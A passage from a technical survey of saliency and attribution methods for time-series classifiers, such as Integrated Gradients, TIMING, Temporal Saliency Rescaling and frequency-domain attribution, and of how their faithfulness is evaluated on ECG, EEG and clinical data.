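Some patterns in a time series have no particular location for a saliency map to mark. EEG rhythms, for example, differ in frequency, and the evidence for a rhythm is spread across the whole recording. In *Post-Hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series*, Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) call such properties latent features and give dominant frequency and trend as examples. They tested Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and LIME on LSTMs and convolutional networks. DeepLIFT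 scores an input by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

The longer journal version, *What about the Latent Space?* (2023), describes ten experiments. In four of them the class depended on whether a signal contained a shapelet, a short characteristic shape lasting a fifth of the signal. In the other six the signals were sums of sine waves, and the class depended on the frequency, the phase shift or the amplitude of the dominant wave. The classifiers' accuracy varied a great deal:

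| Classifier | Shapelet | Frequency | Phase shift | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional network | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| TCN | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

When the class depended on a latent feature, the post-hoc maps were not interpretable, even for accurate classifiers. A few combinations of classifier and feature provide little evidence either way. The LSTM was no better than guessing on phase shift, so no map of it could have shown the phase, and the plain convolutional network did poorly on shapelets, which should have been the easiest case for saliency methods. The accuracy threshold in the 2020 benchmark would have excluded both. But frequency is a fair test, because every classifier scored above 0.9 on it. Schröder and colleagues also ran experiments on a real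 predictive-maintenance dataset with known latent patterns.

This failure is closely related to the problem with PR intervals. A wave's frequency depends on the spacing of its peaks, so no single point has a frequency. A map that colours the whole recording evenly could be faithful, because the network used all of it, and still not show the reader that frequency was the reason for the classification.

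Two remedies change what the explanation describes. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) extends Integrated Gradients to score frequencies instead of time points, which helps if someone already suspects that frequency matters. Schröder and colleagues also tried counterfactual explanations, which compare the signal with a similar one from the other class. These correctly showed the difference in the peaks when the class depended on amplitude or phase.

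### Consistency between maps

A good explanation should not change much when the evidence stays the same. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested this on five real single-channel datasets. They placed each signal near the start, in the middle or near the end of a table of random noise that had four channels and was five thirds as long as the signal. They trained an LSTM, a TCN and a transformer on all three versions, then compared how each saliency method ranked the signal's points across the three positions.

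The measure of agreement was Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Balestra and colleagues also measured recall, here the share of the signal's points that were among the highest-scoring points in the table. The signal fills 15% of the table, so a random map would have a recall of about 0.15. These are the results for an ECG dataset. Feature ablation is occlusion applied to one value at a time, and the recall figures are ranges over the three positions:

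| Network | Integrated Gradients, $\tau$ | Integrated Gradients, recall | Feature ablation, $\tau$ | Feature ablation, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.95 | 0.26–0.27 | 0.74 | 0.24–0.34 |
| TCN | 0.13 | 0.31–0.33 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Transformer | 0.32 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.02 | 0.78–0.83 |

The LSTM's saliency maps agree with each other more than the other models' maps do, but they are the least accurate at locating the signal. Balestra and colleagues explain that the LSTM concentrates on the last time steps, so its maps all highlight the end of the series. Agreement between maps is therefore weak evidence that they are correct.

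Feature ablation on the transformer shows the opposite pattern. It found most of the signal but ranked the points within it almost at random from one position to the next. This matters less if many points carry the same information, but it can mislead a reader who assumes that the darkest stretch of the map is the part that decided the classification.

The robustness test in the same work swapped the channel that held the signal with a noise channel and measured whether the scores moved with the signal. For Integrated Gradients on the ECG data, $\tau$ was 0.97 for the LSTM, 0.21 for the TCN and 0.42 for the transformer. But Balestra and colleagues trained separate networks on the original and the swapped data. Two networks can learn different things from equivalent data, so some of the disagreement may come from the networks rather than the saliency methods.

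*Don’t get me wrong* (2025), a comparison of nine saliency methods on time series, reports that they often give conflicting explanations of the same network. Choosing between the methods requires a measure of which is better, but the measures rank them differently.

### Why the ranking of methods depends on the measure

The usual removal test removes the highest-scoring points together, and Jang and colleagues show that this can favour the worse map. Suppose the predicted class has a probability of 0.6, and a good map ranks two influential points highest. Removing the first lowers the probability to 0.3, and then removing the second raises it back to 0.6. A poor map ranks two weak points highest, each of which lowers the probability by 0.05 when removed. Removing both top points leaves the probability unchanged for the good map, because their effects cancel, but lowers it by 0.1 for the poor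 one.

Their alternative removes the points one at a time and adds up the changes. Let $p_k$ be the list of class probabilities after the removal of the $k$ points with the largest attributions, ignoring sign, so that $p_0$ is the output for the intact signal. The Cumulative Prediction Difference for the top $K$ points is

$$\mathrm{CPD}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert p_k-p_{k-1}\rVert_1$$

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes in all class probabilities. With two classes, when one probability rises, the other falls by the same amount, so the good map scores 1.2 and the poor one 0.2. A higher CPD is better.

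The Cumulative Prediction Preservation works from the other end of the ranking. Let $q_k$ be the class probabilities after the removal of the $k$ points with the smallest attributions:

$$\mathrm{CPP}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert q_k-q_{k-1}\rVert_1$$

A lower CPP is better, since removing points that the map calls unimportant should leave the output alone.

Jang and colleagues compared both kinds of test on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, with a recurrent network that predicted whether a patient would die. The table gives the share of predictions that stayed the same when the top 10% of points were removed at once, where lower is supposed to be better, and the CPD for the top 50 points. Extrmask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ are newer methods designed for time series. TIMING is Jang and colleagues' own variant of Integrated Gradients.

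| Method | Predictions unchanged (lower is better) | CPD (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, ranked with sign | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| Integrated Gradients, ranked by size | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |

The two rows for Integrated Gradients use the same attributions. Ranking them by signed value puts the points that support the prediction first, so their effects don't cancel, and the method's score rises from ordinary to the best in the left-hand column. The removal test is therefore partly a test of whether the top points push in the same direction. On the cumulative measure, plain Integrated Gradients beats all three newer methods, two of them by more than a factor of ten. With 20% of the points removed at once, ContraLSP had the best accuracy score, but its CPD was still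 the lowest.

The methods rank differently again in tests with planted patterns. On an artificial dataset called Switch-Feature, Extrmask and ContraLSP recovered the planted points with higher precision than Integrated Gradients (0.98 and 0.97, against 0.92), but Integrated Gradients had the highest CPD (0.196, against 0.174 and 0.158). Jang and colleagues give more weight to CPD because a network need not use the planted points. That is a good reason if the aim is faithfulness, but the same results could also mean that CPD is flawed.

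One such fault is that CPD counts every movement of the output, up or down. A ranking that alternates between supporting and opposing points inflates the total, so Jang and colleagues advise against using the signs to order the points. Another is that the score depends on what replaces a removed point. The figures above come from replacing points with zeros, which Integrated Gradients also uses as its baseline. When averages were used instead, its CPD halved to 0.172. In a related test that removed 10% of the points, GradientSHAP, a close relative of Integrated Gradients, overtook it when averages replaced the points (0.250 against 0.243). Extrmask stayed well behind at 0.154, so the main result still holds.

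Other researchers have found similar problems with removal tests. Simic, Sabol and Veas, in *Perturbation Effect*, give evidence that the most common removal test is misleading on time series. Baer et al. (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, examine whether the results of such tests depend on the class. For example, if a network associates a flat line with one class, replacing points with zeros will hardly lower the probability of that class, even if the map correctly identifies the most important points.

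The evaluation in *TimeSliver* avoids some of these problems. It tests supporting and opposing points separately, so their effects cannot cancel. For the supporting points, it retrains four kinds of network on only the highest-scoring time points, so the shortened signals are no longer out-of-distribution. However, a new network's accuracy shows that the chosen points contain information about the class, not that the original network used them.

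When only the probability of the predicted class is counted, removing the two segments one after the other lowers the output from 1 to 0 in the AND, averaging and OR models. The steps differ between models, but the changes always add up to 1, so CPD, a cumulative measure, can't show whether a network combined the segments.

CPP does better with the classifier that checks whether two PR intervals match. Replacing the two intervals one after the other changes the output from 1 to 0 and then back to 1. The usual removal test therefore shows no change, but the cumulative total is 2. Integrated Gradients gives both intervals a score of zero and so ranks them last, a mistake that a high CPP would reveal.

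### Segments of EEG

Ma and Wang (2026), in *EEG-Xplain*, tested a more modest claim, that masking the segments with high attributions has the largest effect. They examined five foundation models, large networks trained first on unlabelled EEG and then on a specific task. The task here was to recognise generalised periodic epileptiform discharges, abnormal waves that recur across the scalp at fairly regular intervals.

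Ma and Wang averaged each segment's attribution over many correctly classified recordings. They then replaced one segment at a time with random noise of the same mean and variance and measured how far the model's confidence dropped. The table shows Spearman's $\rho$ between the ranking of segments by attribution and their ranking by confidence drop, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed. An asterisk marks results they report as statistically significant.

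| Model (segments) | Integrated Gradients | Gradient-SHAP | SHAP | LIME | Occlusion | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod (5) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.70 | −0.90* |
| EEGMamba (5) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00* | −0.30 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| LaBraM (5) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| BIOT (9) | 0.70* | 0.64* | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| EEGPT (15) | 0.06 | 0.54* | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.69* | – |

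Only five of the 29 correlations are both positive and significant, and some of those five are doubtful. A random ranking of five segments has a 1 in 120 chance of matching perfectly, so the perfect score for SHAP on EEGMamba is much weaker evidence than the reported significance level of 0.001 suggests. The BIOT figures also look inconsistent, since 0.64 is reported as significant and 0.77 is not, which should be impossible if both come from nine segments.

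The occlusion column is the strangest, because the two rankings for CBraMod and EEGMamba are closer to opposite than to identical. They should nearly match, since occlusion and the test both mask segments. A likely reason is that the attribution and the test replaced masked segments with different values, in which case the choice of values mattered more than the choice of segment. Redundancy may also contribute, because periodic discharges appear in several segments. If any few of those segments are enough for the classifier, masking one changes little, as in the OR model.

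The maps did much better across channels. When CBraMod detected abnormal recordings in another dataset, Integrated Gradients' channel scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the effect of masking each channel. Ma and Wang conclude that attributions are generally more faithful in space than in time. Their test is not really comparable with the 2020 benchmark, which seems to contradict it because the maps there got the time steps right and the channels wrong. Ismail and colleagues looked for the right channels within a single time step, whereas Ma and Wang added up each channel's scores over the whole recording. Ma and Wang also used different datasets for space and time, and a correlation over 16 or more channels is steadier than one over five segments.

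### Tests in which order matters

Most of these experiments plant a pattern at a chosen position and check whether the map highlights that position. Baer's (2026) *xaitimesynth* is software for this design. It builds each signal by adding one localised feature to a background, records the feature's position, and scores a map by how well it matches that position. A map can score perfectly on such a test without revealing anything about relations, because the data contain none. The boxes in the 2020 benchmark are similar, because each raised value is evidence for the class by itself and a network can add the values up.

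Another problem with some of the popular artificial datasets, according to *ShapeX* (2025), is that their planted segments have a much higher amplitude than the rest of the signal, so a method can succeed by marking the high-amplitude parts. The replacement datasets, which *CoLaX* also uses, define the class by the type of a short motif or by the number of motifs. The number of motifs depends on several segments together, but not on their order.

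A dataset called SeqComb-UV comes closer. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) says that each signal contains two short stretches that either rise or fall, and that the class depends on the combination, so a network has to detect both stretches and their directions. But the explanation is scored only on the positions of the stretches, so a map that highlights both gets a perfect score whether or not it shows that the network combined them. Schwenke and Atzmueller's AND, OR and XOR rules also make the class depend on several inputs, but swapping two inputs doesn't change the result.

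Real benchmark data may not test whether a classifier uses the order of time steps either. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, traced the origins of all 128 datasets in the UCR archive, the standard collection for time-series classification, and found that 52 had labels that did not correspond to any real prediction problem. The labels in the ECG dataset that Balestra and colleagues used, for example, record which of two leads the signal came from. Swelam and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which Zhang, Batista and Kanhere rearranged the time steps of every signal in the same way. This hardly changed the accuracy on roughly a third of 112 UCR datasets, so a classifier could do well on those datasets by reading values at fixed positions.

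The archive contains one dataset with the right structure, TwoPatterns. Each signal has two steps hidden in noise. Each step goes up or down, and the class depends on both directions and their order. "Up, then down" and "down, then up" are different classes, although both contain one upward and one downward step.

A test that isolates order could use just those two classes. Every signal would contain one shape A and one shape B, with the label 1 if A comes first and 2 if B does. The presence, number and height of the shapes would then not differ between the classes. The pair should appear at random points in a long signal, because otherwise an early A alone would suggest label 1. The gap between the shapes should also vary, so that a network can't learn "A, gap, B" as one long shape.

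An ideal network gives class 1 a probability of 1 when A comes before B, and 1/2 when one or both shapes are missing. The Shapley value of each shape is therefore 1/4. A control network that ignores order starts from 1/2 and adds 1/4 for each shape it finds. Its output for the full signal is also 1, and each shape again has a Shapley value of 1/4. Even perfectly computed Shapley values would therefore produce the same map for both networks, and that map would get a perfect score on a test of position in both cases.

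Swapping A and B lowers the output of the network that uses order from 1 to 0 but leaves the control's output at 1. Both orders occur in the training data, so the swapped signal is in-distribution, unlike a signal with a section removed. An explanation passes the test if someone who sees only the explanation can predict which network's output the swap will change. The same two networks could be used to test scores for pairs of segments or reads from an external memory.

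A medical version could use artificial ECGs. In one class, the PR intervals before a dropped beat would be 180, 220 and 260 ms, as in type I second-degree AV block, and the other class would have the same three intervals in reverse order.

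## Gradient methods adapted to time series

Plain Integrated Gradients does not treat time specially, yet in the comparison by Jang and colleagues, the inputs it selected had a larger effect on the output of a hospital mortality model than those selected by three newer methods designed for time series. This is a good reason to try repairing gradient-based maps before abandoning them. Many of their known faults come from settings that users can change without retraining the classifier. A user can choose a baseline other than a flat line, take a different path from the baseline to the signal, or compute attributions for frequencies instead of time points.

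### The trouble with a flat baseline

With a baseline of zeros, every intermediate input in Integrated Gradients is the whole recording at reduced height. An ECG at 30% of its height has the same PR intervals, the same order of waves and the same ratio between any two beats. Jang and colleagues object that the gradients are therefore computed only on signals whose temporal relations are intact, and don't show what happens when one of those relations breaks. They also object that the shrunken signals may be out-of-distribution, in which case their gradients may mean little.

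*TimeSliver* reports a result consistent with these objections. On SeqComb-UV, an artificial dataset where the class depends on a combination of two short stretches, plain Integrated Gradients located the stretches with an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.36 ± 0.16. It reached 0.73 ± 0.34 on LowVar, another artificial dataset. Both margins are wide.

One remedy is a more realistic baseline. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, argue that an ECG of zeros corresponds to no physiological condition, and that cardiologists judge changes against a resting ECG. They therefore use a recording made while sitting. Two recordings rarely start at the same point of the heartbeat, so they slide the baseline $b$ along the target $t$ by up to one heartbeat and keep the offset with the largest overlap:

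$$s=\arg\max_{p}\left|\sum_k t_k\,b_{k+p}\right|$$

Using a resting ECG as the baseline could help with heart block. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between signal and baseline, so a flat stretch can get a score if the resting ECG has a wave at that moment. When a PR interval is 40 ms too long, the extra flat line may fall where the baseline has its QRS complex. But a single time shift can't align every beat if the two heart rates differ. Where the beats are misaligned, the input halfway along the path is an average of two traces with two half-height QRS complexes per beat, which is not a realistic heartbeat.

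Getnet and colleagues tried the method on ECGs from 54 people doing seven activities, from sitting to running. The network recognised the activity from the ECG with 98.5% accuracy. The highest scores fell around the P and T waves, which exercise changes, and the lowest around the QRS complex. This makes physiological sense, which suggests that the maps are plausible but does not show that they are faithful to the network.

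Noise is another possible baseline. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection, compares a baseline of zeros with random noise that has the mean and variance of the training data but not the temporal patterns of an EEG. However, the study averages the attributions over time to get one score per channel, so it can't show whether the noise baseline improves their timing.

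### How TIMING works

TIMING, the method of Jang and colleagues, keeps the zeros but scales down only part of the recording at a time. Let $M$ be a table of the same shape as $x$, with a 1 for each point to be scaled and a 0 for each point that stays at full height. With $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the attribution of a scaled point is

$$\mathrm{MaskingIG}_{t,d}(x,M)=x_{t,d}M_{t,d}\int_0^1\frac{\partial F_{\hat y}\big(\alpha M\odot x+(1-M)\odot x\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha$$

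Suppose the mask covers only beat 7 of an ECG. Beat 7 then grows from a flat line to its full height while the other beats stay unchanged, so the gradients are computed on recordings in which beat 7 does not match the rest. These recordings are also closer to the real one than uniformly shrunken copies would be.

A single mask breaks only some of the relations, so the method averages over many random masks. In a simpler version called RandIG, each point has an independent probability $p$ of being scaled, and its attribution is averaged over the masks that scale it. TIMING instead draws $n$ random segments, each in one channel and between $s_{min}$ and $s_{max}$ long, and leaves them unscaled. Jang and colleagues reason that a segment can preserve a meaningful piece of signal, while scattered points rarely form one. For MIMIC-III, where each input is a table of 48 hours by 32 measurements,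 their default is 50 segments of 10 to 48 hours, which leaves somewhat more than half of the table unscaled at each step.

Computing this directly would be slow, because 100 masks with 50 steps each would require 5,000 gradient computations per explanation. Jang and colleagues prove that if the gradients are bounded, one can average over the masks at each step instead of averaging complete integrals. They estimate that average from one new random mask at each step, so 50 steps require 50 gradient computations. An explanation on MIMIC-III takes about 0.04 seconds.

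TIMING also provably keeps two properties of Integrated Gradients. If the signal differs from the baseline at only one point, and the output differs too, that point gets a non-zero score. Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same map.

TIMING does not preserve the completeness of Integrated Gradients. Jang and colleagues state in a proposition headed "Incompleteness" that its attributions need not add up to the change in output, although their abstract describes the method as "maintaining its theoretical properties", meaning those of Integrated Gradients. They accept this loss in order to look at each point in several contexts.

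### What masking reveals about relations

RandIG scores for the AND, averaging and OR models are simple enough to compute by hand. With $p=1/2$, half of the masks that scale segment 1 also scale segment 2, so the two rise together and segment 1 gets its ordinary Integrated Gradients score. In the other half, segment 2 stays at full height, and the integral equals $F(1,1)-F(0,1)$, which is the occlusion score. RandIG averages the two scores. The last column of the table is for the classifier that checks whether two PR intervals match.

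| Score of each segment | AND | Averaging | OR | Matching intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| RandIG, $p=1/2$ | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

TIMING gives the three models different scores, and its map for the OR model is not blank, unlike the one from occlusion. It also gives a clear score to the matching intervals, which Integrated Gradients missed entirely. This would be an improvement for type II heart block, provided that the features are whole PR intervals. On the raw trace, TIMING still multiplies by the signal's value, so a point at zero volts scores zero.

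RandIG's scores can differ between the AND, averaging and OR models because RandIG gives up completeness, the requirement that scores add up to the change in output. In all three models, the two segments are interchangeable and the output rises by 1 between baseline and signal. Any complete method that treats interchangeable segments alike must therefore give each segment 0.5 in every model. The RandIG scores add up to 1.5 for AND, 1 for averaging and 0.5 for OR.

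The discrepancy between the RandIG total and the change in output gives some information about interactions between segments. If a model is a sum of terms that each contain one segment or a product of two, the total at $p=1/2$ exceeds the change in output by half the sum of all the pair interactions. But complementary and duplicate pairs can cancel in that sum, and the map doesn't show which segments are paired. With four segments, every segment scores 0.375 under both the model that pairs 1 with 2 and the model that pairs 1 with 3.

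RandIG also cannot show whether a network uses the order of segments. In the proposed test with shapes A and B, suppose that the order-sensitive network's output depends on the product of the two shapes' heights. RandIG then gives each shape 0.375, compared with 0.25 in the control network, so its maps for the two networks differ, whereas the Shapley maps were identical. But RandIG would also give each shape 0.375 in a network that needs both shapes and accepts them in either order. A high score can therefore be a sign that a segment works together with others, but it does not show which others or in what order.

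Masking also makes no difference when a model is linear, because the gradient is then the same everywhere. This explains why, in *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, Temporal Integrated Gradients got the same scores as Integrated Gradients on three linear forecasting models. On real data, both methods gave 0.20 to a value that the preprint considers irrelevant. TIMING would have done no better on these models.

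The problem shown by the impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues also affects TIMING, although the theorems assume completeness and so do not strictly cover the method. If a model depends on only one point, TIMING gives that point a score of $F(x)-F(x')$, as Integrated Gradients does, so its score is no better a guide to the effect of a small change than the Integrated Gradients score.

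### What TIMING gained in practice

Jang and colleagues tested TIMING on two artificial datasets and six real or simulated ones, mostly with a small recurrent network. The table shows the Cumulative Prediction Difference (higher is better) when zeros replace the 10% of points with the largest attributions.

| Dataset | Task | Integrated Gradients | TIMING |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | death in hospital, from 48 hours of intensive care | 0.549 | 0.597 |
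| PAM | physical activity, from body-worn sensors | 0.573 | 0.602 |
| Boiler | valve fault in a simulated boiler | 0.752 | 1.578 |
| Epilepsy | seizure, from one second of EEG | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| Wafer | fault in semiconductor production | 0.500 | 0.674 |
| Freezer | which of two freezers drew the power | 0.405 | 0.409 |

TIMING had the best score on every dataset, though the gains ranged from 110% on Boiler to 1% on Freezer, where the standard error of each score is about 0.11. Replacing the removed points on MIMIC-III with averages instead of zeros reduced the improvement (0.250 against 0.243), and TIMING only tied with GradientSHAP. TIMING also did better on other kinds of network, raising the score for the top 50 points on MIMIC-III from 0.925 to 1.173 with a convolutional network and from 0.103 to 0.109 with a transformer.

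It is less clear that the gain comes from temporal structure. When the top 50 points on MIMIC-III were replaced with zeros, plain Integrated Gradients scored 0.342, RandIG 0.350 to 0.354 and TIMING 0.366, with standard errors of about 0.02. Using segments instead of random points thus accounted for only about half of an already small gain. The longest segments last 48 hours and cover the entire record of one measurement. When Jang and colleagues limited segments to ten hours, the scores fell to between 0.345 and 0.358, about the same as for random points. Some of the benefit may therefore come from keeping a whole channel intact, which has little to do with relations between time points.

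Results on the artificial datasets are inconclusive. On Switch-Feature, TIMING had the highest cumulative score (0.208), but its area under the recall curve for the planted points was 0.434, compared with 0.851 for ContraLSP. In this dataset, the label at each moment depends on one channel's value at that moment, and earlier values help only to identify which channel that is. The other dataset, State, has no temporal dependency, because its hidden state is drawn with the same probabilities regardless of what came before.

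Jang and colleagues also looked at individual patients. For one patient whose death the network had correctly predicted, TIMING highlighted lactate, a known warning sign. Plain Integrated Gradients highlighted it too, so the example is stronger evidence for signed gradient methods in general than for the masks.

### Temporal Saliency Rescaling

TIMING was not designed for the fault that Ismail and colleagues found in their benchmark, where maps marked the right moments but almost every channel within them. Their remedy, Temporal Saliency Rescaling, can be added to any existing saliency method. It measures how much the map itself changes when part of the input disappears. Let $A_{s,d}(x)$ be the original map's score at time $s$ in channel $d$. The procedure first sets all channels to zero at one time $t$ and adds up the changes:

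$$\Delta_t=\sum_{s,d}\left|A_{s,d}(x)-A_{s,d}(x_{t\leftarrow 0})\right|$$

For each time whose $\Delta_t$ exceeds a threshold, it then masks one channel at a time and computes a channel score $\Delta_d$ in the same way. The final score of a point is the product $\Delta_t\,\Delta_d$. Masking a channel of pure noise should hardly change the map, so a noise channel gets a low score even at an informative time.

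With the plain gradient on a temporal convolutional network, rescaling raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 for the fixed box and from 0.225 to 0.335 for the moving box. Even at 0.399, the map still contains many errors. Rescaling also made most other methods' maps look better. The exception was SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Ismail and colleagues suspect that the noise makes it a poor starting point for rescaling.

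Their description is ambiguous on an important detail, because the text describes masking a channel at time $t$ but the formula beside it sets the whole channel to zero. If the whole channel is masked, its score is the same at every moment, and the product of the time and channel scores can't represent evidence that moves between channels. Evidence in channel 1 at second 10 and in channel 2 at second 40 would produce high scores in four places instead of two. Masking each channel separately at each moment avoids this but takes far more computation, which the threshold is meant to reduce. A three-channel sleep epoch with 6,000 time steps would need up to 24,001 maps, or about 1.2 million gradients with 50-step Integrated Gradients as the starting method.

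Because $\Delta_t$ includes changes in the scores of other moments, it also responds to interactions, which Ismail and colleagues did not set out to measure. With Integrated Gradients, $\Delta_t$ is 1 for each segment in the AND and OR models and 0.5 in the averaging model. It uses absolute values, so it can't distinguish segments that complement each other from segments that duplicate each other. With the plain gradient, it is still 1 in the AND and OR models but 0 in the averaging model, so a classifier that only adds up its evidence would get a blank map.

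The method is most useful for recordings with many channels, such as an EEG, where it helps show which channel mattered at which moment. It does not link one moment to another, and the output "remains a flat attribution map" (*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, 2026).

### Attribution to frequencies and sources

TIMING and Temporal Saliency Rescaling both score time points, which is little help when the class depends on a frequency. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza instead let the user choose what to score. The user picks a transform $T$ that rewrites the signal as a list of components, $z=T(x)$, such as the strengths of its frequencies. The transform must be differentiable and invertible, so that the signal can be recovered from the components. Cross-domain Integrated Gradients then computes, for real-valued components,

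$$\mathrm{IG}_i(z)=(z_i-z'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial\,(F\circ T^{-1})\big(z'+\alpha(z-z')\big)}{\partial z_i}\,d\alpha$$

At each step, the procedure turns the partly scaled components back into a signal, runs the unchanged classifier on it, and takes the gradient of the output with respect to the components. Frequency components are complex numbers, so Kechris and colleagues also derive a version for complex values. Both versions satisfy completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the input and the baseline.

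Attribution over frequencies was tested on a small hand-built network that uses two filters to separate slow waves of about 1 Hz from faster ones of about 4 Hz. A map over time highlighted points at regular intervals, which explains little, while the map over frequencies highlighted only the 1 Hz or the 4 Hz component. For a single sine wave of amplitude $a$ and a filter that amplifies its frequency by a factor $b$, the attribution of that frequency is provably $ab/\pi$, which is the entire output of a network with that one filter.

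The heart-rate example uses KID-PPG, a network that estimates the pulse from a light sensor on the wrist. Arm movements add rhythms to the signal, so the user wants to know whether an estimate came from the heart or from motion. In a recording where the network was off by 0.93 beats per minute, the map highlighted the heart's frequency and its double. In another, where the error was 26.78 beats per minute, it highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart. A clinician could use such a map to discard the second estimate without knowing the true pulse.

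Deleting the top 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66.39 beats per minute on average, compared with 10.13 for the top 3% of time points. This comparison favours frequencies because a clean pulse signal consists mainly of two sine waves, so a few frequencies can hold most of the signal, while a few time points never can. Deleting random frequencies would have been a better control.

The seizure example has such a control. An EEG electrode picks up a mixture of brain activity, muscle activity and electrical noise, which independent component analysis (ICA) separates into sources that are as statistically independent as possible. In a recording that a transformer network had classified as a seizure, the component with most of the epileptic activity received the highest attribution, and the components with muscle activity received almost none. Keeping only the top component changed the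 predicted seizure probability by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 for a random component. Deleting the top component changed it by 0.18, compared with 0.008 for a random one. This is good evidence that the attributions identify the source the network relied on.

The choice of components determines which temporal structure the map can show. A map over frequencies can show a regular rhythm, including the even spacing of its peaks, but not when events happened or in what order, because that information depends on the phases and each frequency gets only a single score. A PR interval that lengthens over three beats isn't a regular rhythm, so it would be spread over many frequencies. ICA only recombines the channels at each moment, so it separates sources but doesn't capture relations between moments.

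Changing the components does not solve the problem of the flat baseline either. For linear transforms such as the Fourier transform, scaling down all components by the same factor scales down the recording by that factor. With a baseline of zeros, the classifier therefore receives the same intermediate inputs as in ordinary Integrated Gradients, and only how the total attribution is divided among the features changes.

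Kechris and colleagues also compared their method with TIMING using the Cumulative Prediction Difference. On the epilepsy data, their method scored 0.144 with frequencies and 0.712 with the cepstrum, a transform that brings out regular repetition, while TIMING scored 0.060. These scores are hard to compare because removing a frequency alters the signal at every moment, unlike removing a time point. No transform scored best on every dataset. On Freezer, the cepstrum scored higher than TIMING (0.726 against 0.409), but frequencies scored lower (0.252). Kechris and colleagues warn that a badly chosen transform can produce tidy but misleading maps.

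### Adding large components first

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) change the path from baseline to input instead of the features. Their method applies singular value decomposition to the difference between baseline and input, splitting this table of numbers into simple patterns, each the product of one profile along the rows and one along the columns. Despite its name, the method does not use frequencies. The path adds the largest patterns first and the smallest last, because the small ones often contain noise that disturbs the gradients. The attributions still add up to the change in output.

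Kim and colleagues tested the method mainly on images, where it gave cleaner maps and usually did better in removal tests. In a pilot study on text, it performed nearly as well as ordinary Integrated Gradients only at settings that made the two paths similar, and they expect the ordering to help most with images. In a 12-lead ECG, the largest pattern would probably contain all the heartbeats, so the path would not separate one beat from another. A single-lead ECG has one column and therefore only one pattern, which makes the method identical to ordinary Integrated Gradients.

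## Perturbation methods that work on whole segments

The scores of perturbation methods depend on what the altered signals look like. The simplest alteration sets a segment to zero, which can create false signs of disease in an ECG. Zeroing one QRS complex makes a normal beat look like a dropped one. A heart-rhythm classifier might then raise its probability of heart block, and the QRS complex's score would partly measure the response to this fake dropped beat.

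Deletion also changes the context of the neighbouring segments. When one beat is deleted, the next beat follows a pause about twice as long as before, and the sudden step to zero at the edge of the deleted stretch can look like a wave. The altered recording may be out-of-distribution, and the network's output for it may then reveal little about how the network treats real recordings. Researchers have tried to fix this by removing meaningful units instead of arbitrary points, or by replacing what they remove with something more realistic than zeros, and often by doing both.

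### FIT, WinIT and Dynamask

FIT, which Tonekaboni and colleagues introduced in 2020, fills gaps with forecasts. It suits models that update their prediction whenever new measurements arrive. If $X_{0:t}$ is the record up to time $t$ and $x_{i,t}$ is the newest value of variable $i$, the score of that value is

$$I_{i,t}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y\mid X_{0:t-1})\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y\mid X_{0:t-1},x_{i,t})\big)$$

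KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The first term is the whole change in the prediction at time $t$. The second is the part left unexplained when only variable $i$ has its new value and a generative model, trained to continue the record from its past, supplies the others. Suppose a patient's predicted risk of death jumps from 20% to 60%, and the new lactate result alone would have raised it to 50%. The two terms are then 0.38 and 0.02, so lactate scores 0.36.

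FIT credits a value only for the change in the prediction at the moment the value arrives, so a sleep spindle would get no credit for determining the stage of a quiet epoch two epochs later. WinIT (Leung and colleagues, 2023) extends the credit over a window. As *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* describes it, WinIT removes a variable's values from time $t$ to the end of the window, repeats the removal from one step later, and credits time $t$ with the difference between the two effects.

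Dynamask, from Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), searches for the map directly. It gives each point a mask value $M_t$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the signal with a replacement $B_t$:

$$X'_t=M_tX_t+(1-M_t)B_t$$

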